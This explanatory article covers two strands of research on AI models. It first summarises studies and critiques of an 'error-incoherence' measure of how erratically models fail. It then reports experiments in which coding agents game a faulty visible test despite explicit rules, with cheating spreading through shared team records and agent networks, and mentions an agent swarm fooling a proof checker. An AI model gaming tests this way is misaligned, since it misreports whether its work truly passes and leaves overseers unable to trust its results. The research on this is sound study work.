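Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The "error-incoherence" is the share that comes from scatter, with both quantities added up over all questions:

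error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model passes half the tests in a set of coding tasks. If it always passes the same half, its variance and incoherence are both 0. If it has an even chance of passing each test, the squared bias and variance for each test are both 0.25, so the incoherence is 0.5. Someone who has watched a few runs can predict which tests the model will fail next in the first case, but not in the second.

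Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 answers to each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size varied. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced incoherence.

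The researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew the best behavior exactly:

1. They took a bowl-shaped mathematical function with a single lowest point.
2. They used a standard optimizer, which always takes a step of fixed length in the steepest direction, to generate many paths toward that point.
3. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the optimizer's next step from the current position.
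4. They let each trained model find its own way down by following its own predictions.

Incoherence rose with the number of steps. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. A forecaster could predict the average end point of a large model's runs quite well, but would be less certain about any single run.

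Models reason longer about harder questions, so the effects of reasoning length are hard to separate from those of difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Critics have suggested another explanation, that a short argument may make only one or two answers to a question plausible, while a long one can support more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, even if long reasoning didn't make models erratic.

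*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although its errors are tiny. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the small transformers missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, not because they had a different goal.

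In a reply, Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications. Their revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". They now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. The narrow measure is still useful for forecasting because it shows how well a model's past mistakes on a task predict its next ones.

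### An accepted cheat on an unchanged task

A model's usual behavior on a task can also change when it sees what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

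Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

One sentence in the team instructions also encouraged cheating, even before any teammate had cheated. It explained that code counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. Single agents who read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid therefore also varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents who cheated:

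| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's. Much of the effect therefore came from the example itself, which showed agents a way to cheat and indicated that the check had accepted it.

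Both parts seem to matter. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

In MDP terms, the shared record is part of what the agent observes, so a specification that omits it is incomplete. A forecaster who knew only the programming problem and how often Luna cheated when working alone would expect about 7% of agents to cheat and would be wrong about most of those who saw an accepted cheat. The agent's own recent history also affects whether it cheats. In a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

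Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a forecaster also has to know how the problem affects the temptation to cheat.

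Cheating can spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which one agent found a way to fool a proof checker, and others came across fraudulent proofs in a shared library. In such incidents, it is hard to tell whether agents were influenced by others' cheating or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in another swarm probably wouldn't have found the message board that spread the exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's comparison of 94% with 4% raises a similar doubt, because live teammates wrote those records, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may have tempted the others too. In several later experiments, Vaid planted the record to control which agents saw a cheat.
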